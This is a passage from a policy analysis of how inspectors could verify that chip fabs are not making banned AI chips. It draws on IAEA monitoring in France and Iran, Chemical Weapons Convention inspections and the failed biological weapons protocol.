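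Scheduled visits are still better for jobs that need preparation and involve things the operator can't easily move. Inspectors could count lithography machines, check the floor plan and reconcile a year's wafer starts with shipments on dates that suit the fab. A surprise inventory of 150,000 wafers would be a heavy burden on both the inspectors and the fab.

Experience in France suggests that scheduled visits are also easier to replace. The IAEA used to visit Georges Besse II, one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world, every month to check cylinders, which the operator had to keep on site until then. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes a system introduced in November 2020 that automatically sends inspectors data from the plant's scales. The system ended the monthly visits and the duty to hold cylinders,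 and cut the IAEA's inspection days by 60%. The agency kept the annual inventory and the unannounced visits, partly because inspectors need to check that the data are genuine. Euratom did not cut its own inspections, so part of the IAEA's reduction depended on having a second inspectorate on site.

Holding finished goods would also help at a fab. If the fab kept finished wafers for 14 days, a banned batch would be on site for 104 days instead of 90, and six visits a year with perfect detection would catch it 82% of the time instead of 77%. But at an assumed $20,000 a wafer, a fab making 50,000 wafers a month would be holding about $460 million of stock. Two extra visits a year would improve the odds of detection slightly more and cost far less.

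### Getting into the cleanroom

An enrichment plant cannot take apart a rearranged cascade in two hours, but a fab's overhead transport system can move a wafer carrier to the other end of the building in minutes. Inspectors would also lose time at the door putting on hooded suits, gloves and boots, because people shed particles that ruin chips. They would have to leave ordinary paper and unapproved electronics outside.

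An agreement could reduce this delay by training inspectors in advance and keeping their equipment at the fab under seal. It would also need a way to monitor the fab between their arrival and their entry. Boyer and colleagues suggested that the IAEA could switch on cameras at the feed stations as soon as it announced an inspection. At a fab, inspectors could receive a live record of every wafer carrier's movements from the moment they arrived. Stopping the transport system would be simpler but much more expensive, since some wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps.

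Modern fabs keep wafers in sealed carriers, which reduces the danger from visitors on the cleanroom floor. The risk comes when someone opens a carrier. The fab's own inspection machines can open carriers safely, but inspectors would have to trust the machines' readings. The IAEA has the same problem with operators' scales and checks them with sealed weights. Fab inspectors could bring sealed reference wafers with known patterns and check whether the machines report the patterns correctly.

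The idea that Gordon and colleagues doubted in 1981 may also be worth reconsidering. Inspectors could stay outside the cleanroom while fab staff took selected carriers to a sealed reader. This would protect the wafers and most of the fab's secrets, and a fixed reader would avoid the difficulty of tracking a portable one. But inspectors would still need to confirm that staff had brought the right carrier.

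**Travel** arrangements can reveal an inspection days ahead, because if an inspector applies for a visa or books a flight for it, the host government can warn the operator. Inspectors would therefore need long-term visas and probably a permanent office nearby. This would be especially delicate in Taiwan, whose government would have to decide whether to let Chinese officials live within two hours of TSMC's main fabs. Using inspectors from other countries would be easier, if Beijing accepted their findings. Travel can also stop altogether. During the Covid pandemic, when inspectors couldn't easily visit Georges Besse II, they used its data system to keep checking the plant's accounts.

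Escorts can cause further delay. Nuclear Policy 101 notes that under standard safeguards agreements, the state may send its own representatives along with inspectors as long as they don't hold up the work. A fab agreement should specify what happens if no escort is available, because otherwise an operator with something to hide could delay inspectors by claiming to have no escorts.

This matters most at night, because leading fabs run around the clock and a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the time. If inspectors came only in office hours, an operator could keep carriers of banned wafers in a storeroom during the day and process them in the evenings and at weekends. The batch would take somewhat longer, but it would never be on the line when inspectors were there. Inspectors need the right to arrive at any hour, including three on a Sunday morning, and they need to use it often enough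 that the night shift expects them.

Operators can also give innocent-sounding reasons for keeping inspectors out of an area. Goldston and colleagues note that an enrichment plant could say it had shut a unit for maintenance while it was really rearranging the pipes. If this happened often, investigating every case would burden the IAEA. A fab could use the same excuse, since fabs constantly take machines out of service, and a contamination alarm would be an even better one. Inspectors could accept a short delay if they could watch the exits and see the area afterwards, and the agreement could treat repeated alarms on inspection days as grounds for a longer visit.

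### Which IAEA tools could transfer to AI

Wider use of the IAEA's methods doesn't have to wait for a treaty. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. It discusses three in detail and rates how feasible an AI version would be:

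| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of model releases, research, company statements and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by AI developers, such as audits and incidents | Medium |
| Itemised inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

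These ratings mostly reflect how much permission each tool needs. Independent researchers could build the database without asking a government or company, while compulsory inventories would require an international body with the power to demand them. None of the three is an inspection, and the proposals concern AI developers and data centres, not fabs.

The IAEA's methods for collecting information could be adapted to chip plants. Its database collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and software ranks each item by likely relevance. Analysts then check the entries for their assigned countries, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. A chip version could track fab construction, equipment sales and job advertisements. It would be cheap and might help inspectors choose which fab to visit next, but they could not use it to determine what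 was on the wafers.

The low rating for inventories matters less for a safeguards agreement, because the agreement would create the missing authority. A fab's inventory would list its lithography machines, mask sets and wafers in production. Krawec recommends comparing operators' declarations with open sources and with inspectors' own findings, as the IAEA does. For a fab, that could mean checking the machine list against suppliers' sales announcements before a scheduled visit, and checking the wafer list against a few hundred wafers during an unannounced visit at night.

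## Remote monitoring of Iran's centrifuge workshops

An inspector who visits a fab twelve times a year misses most of what happens there. Cameras and other sensors could cover the time between visits, but inspectors have rarely used them to monitor manufacturing under an international agreement. The best example is Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, which let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, as well as the plants that enriched uranium. This monitoring ran for about five years before Iran began to shut it down.

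### What the IAEA recorded

The deal focused on rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges, and on bellows, the thin flexible joints that connect lengths of tube in some models. *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, published by the EEAS (the EU's diplomatic service), required Iran to give the IAEA an inventory of all its tubes and bellows and report any changes. Inspectors could count and number these parts, even inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the machines that made them and let the IAEA monitor those machines continuously, to check that they were used only for centrifuges the deal allowed. These terms were to last 20 years.

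A centrifuge workshop makes production machines, so its closest equivalent in the chip industry would be a factory that builds lithography machines. Inspectors could still use similar monitoring equipment in a fab, where the finished items are chips.

The workshop recordings stayed in Iran, and inspectors could collect and review them until February 2021. Electronic seals could transmit their status to inspectors within a nuclear site, and Iran agreed to help send readings automatically to IAEA offices at individual sites. The annex did not provide for a direct link to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

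The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) put the cost of all the agency's monitoring under the deal, plus the wider access under the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year. That is about a twentieth of the price of one EUV lithography machine.

### Recordings that inspectors could not read

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments. On 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. Under a temporary compromise, the IAEA's equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but the agency could no longer see the results. The two sides extended this by a month, and after that Iran gave only informal indications that the equipment was still running. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, Iran's envoy later said that Iran would hand over the memory cards only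 when it resumed implementing the deal.

If diplomats had restored the deal, inspectors could have used the recordings to work out what the workshops had made, but until then the cameras gave them no warning. The same arrangement would be a serious weakness in a chip agreement, because a fab could finish a banned batch and ship it long before anyone watched the recording.

Local storage also put the evidence at risk. On 23 June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. Iran took down the four IAEA cameras there. The agency asked to see them in July and again in August, and inspectors did so on 4 September, 73 days after the incident. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that two cameras looked intact, one was severely damaged, and one was in pieces, with its recording unit and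 storage medium missing.

Iran insisted that the sabotage had destroyed the records. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, found it "very strange" that the unit had disappeared, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. The public still doesn't know whether Iran was right. If the camera had sent its images to Vienna as it took them, the dispute would have concerned at most a few minutes of footage.

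Later in September, Iran let inspectors service their equipment and replace the storage media, but not at the Karaj workshop. The media would stay in the country under both IAEA and Iranian seals, so neither side could open them without the other noticing. The IAEA (2021) reported on 26 September that Iran had refused to let inspectors into the workshop that day. Iran turned them away twice more in October, amid reports that the workshop was making parts again, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. The two sides agreed on new cameras only in December (IAEA 2021).

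### Removal and the position since the strikes

In June 2022, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran, the country began removing 27 cameras and an instrument that measured enrichment at Natanz, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The IAEA (2022) reported that on 9 June inspectors took down their cameras at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Isfahan, and left the cameras and recordings there in sealed storage. Grossi warned that within three to four weeks the agency would lose its continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record on which its findings depend.

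The workshops had been without cameras for three years when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The strikes destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit workshops in Tehran and Isfahan. The IAEA learned this from commercial satellite images, which could show a wrecked building but not whether anyone had moved the machines out beforehand. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. American and Israeli forces attacked again from February 2026. They struck Karaj a second time, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).

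In June 2026 the IAEA could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it had stopped making them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) attributes this to the agency's lack of access to the workshops since February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. By mid-November the power station at Bushehr was the only one of Iran's main nuclear sites that inspectors had visited since the 2025 war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

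Iran's stated reason was that President Trump kept threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Governments considering sensors in their fabs would probably worry about attacks too, since live data on which lines are running could help an enemy choose targets. This is a particular concern under MIRI's draft, which provides for military strikes.

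### Why nobody can fill the gap later

In its September 2025 report, the IAEA wrote that it had "lost continuity of knowledge in relation to the production and current inventory of centrifuges". It added that this continuity "will not be possible to restore".

Inspectors can count only the centrifuges they are shown. If Iran presented 3,000 spare centrifuges, inspectors could confirm that number. To know whether Iran had others, they would need to know how many it had made, which they could learn only from the production records. If the workshops had secretly made 50 centrifuges a month (an invented figure) between February 2021 and the strikes of June 2025, the total would be about 2,600, enough for roughly 16 cascades of the size Iran has used for its advanced models. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants during those years, but they would not have seen centrifuges kept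 in a secret store.

Purchase records might give an upper limit for production, since rotors need special materials. But the IAEA reported in 2021 that it could not confirm to what extent Iran was making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that had never been under the agency's surveillance. If Iran released the sealed recordings and they were still readable, they would help with the period up to June 2022, but there are no recordings from after that.

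The agency described its loss of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium differently, saying it "urgently needs to be addressed". Inspectors checked the uranium until the day before the attacks, so they have a recent figure to compare with whatever they find. Their last good figure for centrifuges dates from early 2021.

A short gap in monitoring would matter less at a fab than at a centrifuge workshop, because a batch of advanced wafers spends about 90 days on the line. If the sensors failed for 30 days, any batch made partly in that time would also spend at least 60 days on the line before or after the failure. Inspectors who got in quickly could sample the unfinished wafers. If the gap lasted 73 days, as long as inspectors waited to see the Karaj cameras, they might be able to observe the batch for only 17 days. Karaj went without working cameras for nearly six months, which is long enough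 for a fab to start and finish a batch unseen. A chip agreement should therefore set a deadline for inspectors to enter after any loss of data, and that deadline should be much shorter than the production time.

The same gap would do more harm at a factory that makes lithography machines. If China builds about 20 immersion machines in 2027, as expected, around ten could leave the factory during a six-month gap. One or two might be enough for a small secret fab, and each could make chips for many years. Inspectors would have to search the whole country for the missing machines, though they would have a better chance of finding them than hidden centrifuges, because lithography machines are enormous and need regular servicing.

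### Making a sensor trustworthy

Inspectors have to rely on instruments left in the operator's building for months, so they start with a sealed case that shows damage if opened. The seal has to cover the whole path from the thing measured to the recorder, because an operator who can't open a power meter may still be able to move its clamp to another cable.

Inside the case, the sensor adds a digital signature to each record, calculated from the data and a secret key. Without the key, anyone who changes the record afterwards can't produce a matching signature. Numbering the records also reveals whether any have been deleted. Signed data need not be secret, so the fab could read every message before it left the building to check that it contained no process settings, but couldn't alter it without being detected.

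A signature proves where the data came from but not that the scene was genuine. An operator could put a photograph of an empty room in front of a camera, and the camera would sign pictures of the photograph. Two cameras with overlapping views make this harder, as does a small lamp in the room that flashes in a sequence only the inspectors know in advance.

Sensors should also send a regular message to confirm that they are working, so that inspectors can treat silence as an alarm. Some alarms will come from ordinary faults. If a fab had 500 sensors and each failed once every five years, inspectors would have about two failures a week to investigate. The sensors would need to overlap enough that one broken camera didn't leave a machine unwatched.

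Backup batteries keep a sensor running through a power cut, so the host can't easily blame an outage for missing data, but the host can still switch the sensor off. In June 2022 Iran's atomic energy organisation released a video that it said showed its workers switching off both the mains and the backup batteries of two IAEA cameras, according to The National's *Iran removing basically all monitoring equipment imposed by nuclear deal* (2022). No engineering can prevent this. A treaty can only ensure that other states find out within hours and agree in advance on the consequences, for example that the affected line must stop until inspectors have been inside.

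Inspectors must also visit the equipment. The IAEA normally services devices that don't regularly transmit to Vienna at least every three months. On these visits, inspectors can replace batteries and storage, check the seals, test each sensor against a reference they bring, and see whether the operator has built a new doorway that no camera covers. Sensors that transmit continuously would still need visits, but could probably go longer between them.

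Chipmakers might accept local storage more readily than a live link to a foreign capital. One compromise is to send out a short digital fingerprint of each recording and keep the recording at the fab under joint seals. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but inspectors can use it later to verify that the recording has not been changed. Fingerprints would not have solved the problem in Iran, where the government kept the recordings. An agreement on fabs would therefore have to specify when inspectors may open the recordings, and treat a refusal as a violation.

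### What each kind of data would reveal at a fab

Sensors on chip-making machines are part of Baker's verification plan, and a fab also collects vast amounts of data for its own use. The most useful data tend to be both the most sensitive and the easiest for the operator to falsify:

| Source | What it shows | What it leaks | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Which machines are there, and how carriers and people move | Layout, machine models, maintenance routines | Work outside the camera's view |
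| Power meters | Whether a machine is running, and roughly how hard | How busy the fab is | Use an unmetered cable, or run dummy wafers as cover |
| Tool logs | The recipe, mask, wafer and time for each step | Process settings | Edit the log, or put a false code on a mask |
| Factory software | Each carrier's product, customer, position and scrap | Customers' orders and the fab's yields | Enter a false product name |

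A camera above the loading port of a lithography machine could count the carriers going in, but it could not show which ones held AI wafers, because the carriers look alike. Inspectors could limit the confidential information it captures by pointing it only at the port. They could also limit a power meter to recording an average every 15 minutes, which would show whether the machine was in use. Thousands of readings a second might reveal the timing of each exposure, which would be valuable to a rival.

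Tool logs come much closer to what inspectors want to know. A lithography machine's log can show which mask it used and how it laid out the exposures on the wafer. The layout alone doesn't show whether the chips are for AI, because one exposure can hold either a single large AI die or several phone dies. The operator controls the computers that store the logs, and so could edit them. A signing device built in by the machine's manufacturer would make any edits detectable, but the log would still record whatever code was on the mask, even if an AI chip's mask carried a phone chip's code. Inspectors would therefore still need to examine and register the masks. If a Chinese company made both the machine and the signing device, the US government would probably not trust the signature.

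The factory's own software has the fullest records, but taken alone it is the least trustworthy source, because the operator writes every entry. Still, falsifying the records takes more than entering a false product name. Fabs use this software to direct each machine through its next step, so an AI wafer disguised as a phone wafer must still get the AI wafer's recipe and, later, the right electrical test. Someone therefore has to keep a second, accurate set of instructions, which inspectors could look for and an unhappy employee could copy.

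Each source is more useful when inspectors compare it with the others. Suppose a fab prints 80 layers on each wafer and leaves 500 of a month's 50,000 wafers out of its records. The records would then omit 40,000 lithography passes, or 1% of the total, which a good independent counter could detect. But fabs strip and repeat a layer when it prints badly, so the operator could claim the extra passes were repeats, and inspectors would have to check the fab's usual repeat rate.

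### A closed line and a running one

Two events in April 2022 show how much easier it is to monitor machines that are not running. Iran had moved the production machines from Karaj to Natanz. Inspectors found them still under IAEA seals and concluded that they "were not operating" (IAEA, 2022). At Isfahan, cameras were installed in a workshop that was ready for use, but the agency couldn't see the recordings, so it couldn't confirm whether production had begun, according to another IAEA report (2022).

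Iran asked for cameras at Natanz so that it could use the machines. Inspectors installed the cameras before they removed the seals, which left no gap in the monitoring. A fab reopening after a closure could follow the same procedure.

Inspectors could monitor a closed fab with seals on the lithography machines' power supplies, a power meter on each machine and a few cameras. A single meter for the whole site would be less reliable, because an owner who hoped to reopen would keep the air filters and some pumps running to protect the equipment. Since any wafer would be a violation, inspectors could resolve an alarm with a quick visit, and the sensors would reveal almost nothing about how the fab makes chips.

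On a running line, activity is normal, so inspectors have to judge what it is for. Remote sensors can help them check that the list of wafers is complete and that nobody has moved a machine or used an unregistered mask. Sensor data can also help them decide when to visit, such as on a Saturday if a line is unusually busy at weekends. But inspectors would still have to examine wafers from the line, or trust a machine to do it. They could therefore rely mainly on remote monitoring if a state promised to close its fabs, but not if it promised to make only phone chips.

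### How often treaties use remote monitoring

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, compares how arms control agreements organise their checks. It uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so it is an early look at the data.

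Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an international institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The published figure is a ratio, without overall rates for remote monitoring or on-site inspection, so we can't tell whether remote monitoring is common even among institutions. The ratio also isn't evidence that remote monitoring works better, since an agency with permanent staff and hundreds of plants to cover has more reason to invest in cameras than two governments that each watch one factory gate.

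They conclude that an AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use on-site inspections as a backstop. The monitoring would draw on power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer. This seems sensible for data centres, where power use is a good indicator of activity. For a fab that makes both phone chips and AI chips, on-site inspections should probably come first, since the decisive evidence is on the wafers. MIRI's draft also departs from the historical pattern, because it would have many members but leave inspections to the states' own staff.

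Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify a problem in recruiting inspectors for AI development. They put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Recruitment may be easier for fab inspections because chip engineers generally earn much less than those AI engineers, though an inspectorate would still have to compete with TSMC for people who can read a tool log.

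Their most useful idea for fabs is to have unusual data trigger an inspection automatically. They argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally, so inspections shouldn't depend on anyone being willing to make an accusation. At a fab, the trigger could be a broken seal, a mismatch between the counter and the log, or a sensor that had sent no data for a day. An automatic trigger would avoid the vetoes in MIRI's draft, but inspectors would still need the host to let them in, which Iran refused to do at Karaj three times in two months.

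## Inspections of commercial chemical plants

Iran shut inspectors out of workshops its government controlled, but most fabs belong to companies, which also worry about commercial rivals. The main example of international inspectors visiting ordinary private factories is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons but allows nearly all the industrial chemistry that could produce them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants to check whether they match what governments have declared. It had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

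### Four tiers of plants

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by their use in weapons and industry. A fourth tier covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but might be able to. The notice periods and time limits below come from the UK government's guide for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), and the inspection numbers from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

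| Tier | What it covers | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents | 24 hours | No limit | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Weapons chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Weapons chemicals and ingredients that industry uses in bulk | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
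| Other chemical production facilities | Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

The inspection threshold for a Schedule 2 site ranges from 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. The threshold for the two lower tiers is 200 tonnes.

The last tier is the closest match for a phone-chip fab, because inspectors visit these plants based on what they could make. They check in particular that the plants are not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the rules for this tier. The OPCW picks sites at random, but weights the choice by geography, by what it knows about each site and by member states' proposals. No site can receive more than two of these visits a year. Each country's total for the two lower tiers is also capped at three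 visits plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 visits, whichever is fewer.

### How often inspectors come

Roughly 5,000 sites worldwide are liable to inspection, so at 200 visits a year each site is visited about once every 25 years on average. British records allow a more exact calculation for the last tier. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 66 sites that declared organic chemicals in 2025, of which inspectors visited three. From 2016 to 2025 inspectors made 40 visits, and the yearly site counts add up to 773, so the average site was visited about once every 19 years. The pandemic lengthened this interval, which is about 15 years if 2020 to 2022 are excluded.

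Inspectors visit the more dangerous plants more often. The UK government says inspections are, on average, two to three years apart at Schedule 1 sites and three to four years apart at Schedule 2 sites.

The cap keeps visits rare even when the OPCW has the staff for more. Britain received six visits to organic chemical sites in 2024, the most the formula allowed. A country with 1,000 sites in the two lower tiers could receive only 20 visits a year, an average of one per site every 50 years.

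This formula would work poorly for fabs. A country with 20 leading fabs would get at most four visits a year. By the earlier formula for random visits, inspectors would have about a 5% chance of catching a 90-day batch at any one fab, even if they detected every banned wafer present when they visited. But there are far fewer fabs than chemical plants, so inspectors could visit each one more often. If they made 200 visits a year to the 80 or so modern fabs of the four large chipmakers, each fab would get an average of 2.5 visits, and the chance would rise to about 46%.

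The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though in March it warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. Late payments by member states also forced it to use up its reserve fund in October 2025, which covers at most about five weeks of work, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). A fab inspectorate would need a larger reserve, because a fab could make a batch of chips in a few months without inspections.

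### What inspectors see and sample

A team usually has two to four inspectors. After a briefing from the company, they may ask to see production areas, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment areas and disused buildings. They also look at air filters and first-aid rooms, presumably because a plant that secretly made nerve agents would need protection and medicines that its declared products don't require.

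The inspectors then compare the company's records with its declaration. For listed chemicals, they calculate a mass balance, checking that what the site made and bought matches what it used, sold, lost and still has. At plants in the last tier, the treaty gives inspectors access to records only if they and the host agree that it would help. Britain, however, tells its companies to have the records ready.

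Inspectors can also test for listed chemicals. Site staff take the samples while inspectors watch, and the inspectors normally analyse them on site with their own equipment. At plants in the last tier, samples can go to an outside laboratory only if the host government agrees. Sampling is rare. Six sampling missions were planned and completed in 2025, making up 3% of that year's inspections. Sampling is still valuable because chemicals, unlike chips, leave traces that can remain even if the plant is cleaned during the five days' notice.

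### Managed access, step by step

Companies can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The UK government's guide describes how this works in practice.

Before the visit, the company decides what is both confidential and irrelevant to the inspection. It raises these items at the opening briefing, and the inspectors, the company and government officials agree on a plan for the visit. The company can then remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area.

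If the company doesn't want inspectors to see everything in a category, it can offer "random selective access". The inspectors might choose one building out of several, or one filing cabinet, and the company can redact unrelated secrets from the documents before handing them over. The company doesn't know in advance which building or cabinet the inspectors will choose, so hiding evidence in any of them is risky.

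A company that covers something up must still show that it obeys the convention. If inspectors can't see enough to rule out Schedule 1 production, or the records are too poor for a mass balance, they can record an "uncertainty". Uncertainties are very rare, and they embarrass the host government because they suggest to every other member state that the country may be breaking the treaty. A British company that caused one by refusing access or keeping inadequate records could face prosecution. The guide also warns companies to use managed access sparingly, since routine use looks suspicious.

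### National authorities and confidential data

Every member state has a national authority that deals with the OPCW. Britain's authority collects companies' declarations, meets inspectors at the airport, and checks their passports and equipment. Its escort team, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory, stays for the whole inspection. The escorts help the inspectors get what they need and stop them from going beyond their mandate.

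The authority also telephones the company as soon as it learns of an inspection. This is harmless when the treaty gives five days' notice, but it would ruin a surprise visit to a fab. The government might also own part of the fab or regard it as a national champion. Under a chip agreement, inspectors should therefore notify the authority only when they reach the gate, and the authority's escorts should be based near the fab.

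The system also depends on each government to pass the necessary laws and submit its declarations on time. In March 2026, 131 member states reported having all the basic laws that the convention requires, 36 had some of them, and 26 had none or had not reported any, according to the OPCW (2026). Of the 101 states that had declared their 2024 activities by March 2026, 25 had missed the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). A chip agreement would involve fewer and richer governments, but inspectors would need the fab's records every day rather than once a year.

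The rules on confidential data cover the whole visit. Inspectors work in a room that they lock and seal. Before the inspectors leave, the company reviews a draft of their report, points out any business secrets and agrees how confidential the report should be. British officials then check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime in Britain.

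Hackers can still target the information that reaches the OPCW in The Hague. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign. An agency with data on leading fabs would be at least as attractive a target, so it should store as little of that data as possible.

### Challenge inspections

Any member state can demand an inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member state. The host gets 12 hours' notice, and the inspectors can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The host cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it. Under MIRI's draft, a single veto would be enough to block an inspection.

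A host can still delay inspectors by arguing about the boundary of the area they may enter, and the convention gives it up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them in. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, but at a fab this would not stop the operator from destroying wafers inside.

By October 2025, more than 28 years after the convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW still holds exercises to prepare for one.

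The prospect of an inspection may keep some governments within the rules, and supporters of the convention can read this record as successful deterrence. But that prospect did not deter Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its chemical weapons programme and went on using the weapons. OPCW staff identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration, and 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. Other governments had ample grounds to request a challenge inspection of Syria but never did.

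**Fear of retaliation** fits the Syrian case better. A government that accuses another may face a demand to open its own sensitive sites, or a dispute with the accused government's allies, which in Syria's case included Russia.

Governments may also be **reluctant to reveal intelligence**. To send inspectors to the right building, the accuser might have to disclose what it learned from an informant or a satellite. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accuser could lose its source and the suspect would claim to be innocent. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because governments seldom announce requests they decided not to make.

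States also had less confrontational options. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the convention's clarification procedure to ask Sudan about alleged chemical weapons use. The OPCW cannot start this procedure itself. In Syria, states relied on special OPCW teams that examined the country's declaration and investigated attacks. This produced a lot of evidence but did not get inspectors into all the hidden sites. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW found that the programme might have involved more than 100 locations.

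Fear of retaliation, secrecy about intelligence and the availability of milder options could all have contributed, and together they explain the record better than deterrence does. This strengthens the case for routine unannounced visits, which inspectors can make without accusing anyone.

A later episode in Syria shows why inspectors also need to secure evidence quickly. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The agency advised Syria's new government, which was cooperating, to keep them where they were, but the area was too dangerous for inspectors to visit until January 2026. Syrian officials then said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard in December and had reportedly been destroyed there. Inspectors who suspect a fab should ask for seals and a live camera the same day, even if they can't get there for a week.

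### Why a similar plan for biology failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would endanger both biodefence work and companies' confidential information. The American drug industry had also opposed routine visits. The negotiations collapsed. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that a stronger treaty is unlikely soon but would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

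The United States objected to the visits partly to protect trade secrets, and this objection carried more weight because it also expected the visits to achieve little. Inspectors can compare tonnes of chemicals with a company's accounts, but this method works badly for microbes, because a laboratory can grow a large culture from a tiny sample and destroy it quickly.

The chemical industry also had more reason to cooperate. Members of the chemical convention may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, so a company could lose business if its country stayed out. The main American chemical trade association supported ratification. MIRI's draft and Belfield's proposal would give chipmakers a similar incentive by reserving chips or chipmaking machines for members.

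Inspectors can count wafers in a fab, as they can measure chemicals in a chemical plant, but a chipmaker's know-how may be as valuable as a drug company's. To keep a chip agreement from failing as the biological protocol did, negotiators would need to show, preferably through trials in a working fab, that inspectors can find AI wafers without learning how the fab makes its chips.

### A managed-access visit to a fab

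Suppose a fab is allowed to make phone chips but not AI chips. The following outline combines the inspection rules for chemical plants with the two-hour entry rule for enrichment plants.

Before any visit, the operator declares its floor plan, its lithography machines and the die size of every product. It also sends the locked daily list of wafer carriers described earlier. The operator and the inspectorate agree in advance on what the operator may cover, because two hours is too little time to negotiate. The fab could then fit screens that go blank at the push of a button and permanent covers for sensitive equipment.

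**During the visit**, inspectors ask only questions that bear on the ban:

| Question | What the operator shows | What it may cover |
|---|---|---|
| Are these all the lithography machines? | Every room, and each machine's serial number | Control screens and the insides of machines |
| Is this carrier on today's list? | The carrier's code and position | The customer's name |
| Could these dies be AI chips? | Die size, and a pass or fail reading for dense contacts | The circuit pattern |
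| What happened to the missing wafers? | The scrapped wafers and that batch's record | The yield of the whole fab |

Inspectors may not ask about temperatures, gas mixtures, exposure settings or why one process works better than another. They choose the carriers, and fab staff bring them to a sealed reader. This is a form of random selective access, and the rules must address the risk that the operator will withhold some carriers. In the illustrative fab, the 500 banned wafers fill only 20 of 2,000 carriers, so an operator that could withhold even 1% of its carriers without penalty could withhold exactly those 20.

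If the operator refuses to open a carrier, for example because it holds a customer's secret prototype, the inspectors seal the carrier and keep it in sight. The operator then has a few hours to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question. It might let a single inspector look, or cover all of the wafer except one edge of one die. If that fails, both sides call a technical panel that is on duty day and night and includes experts both governments approved beforehand.

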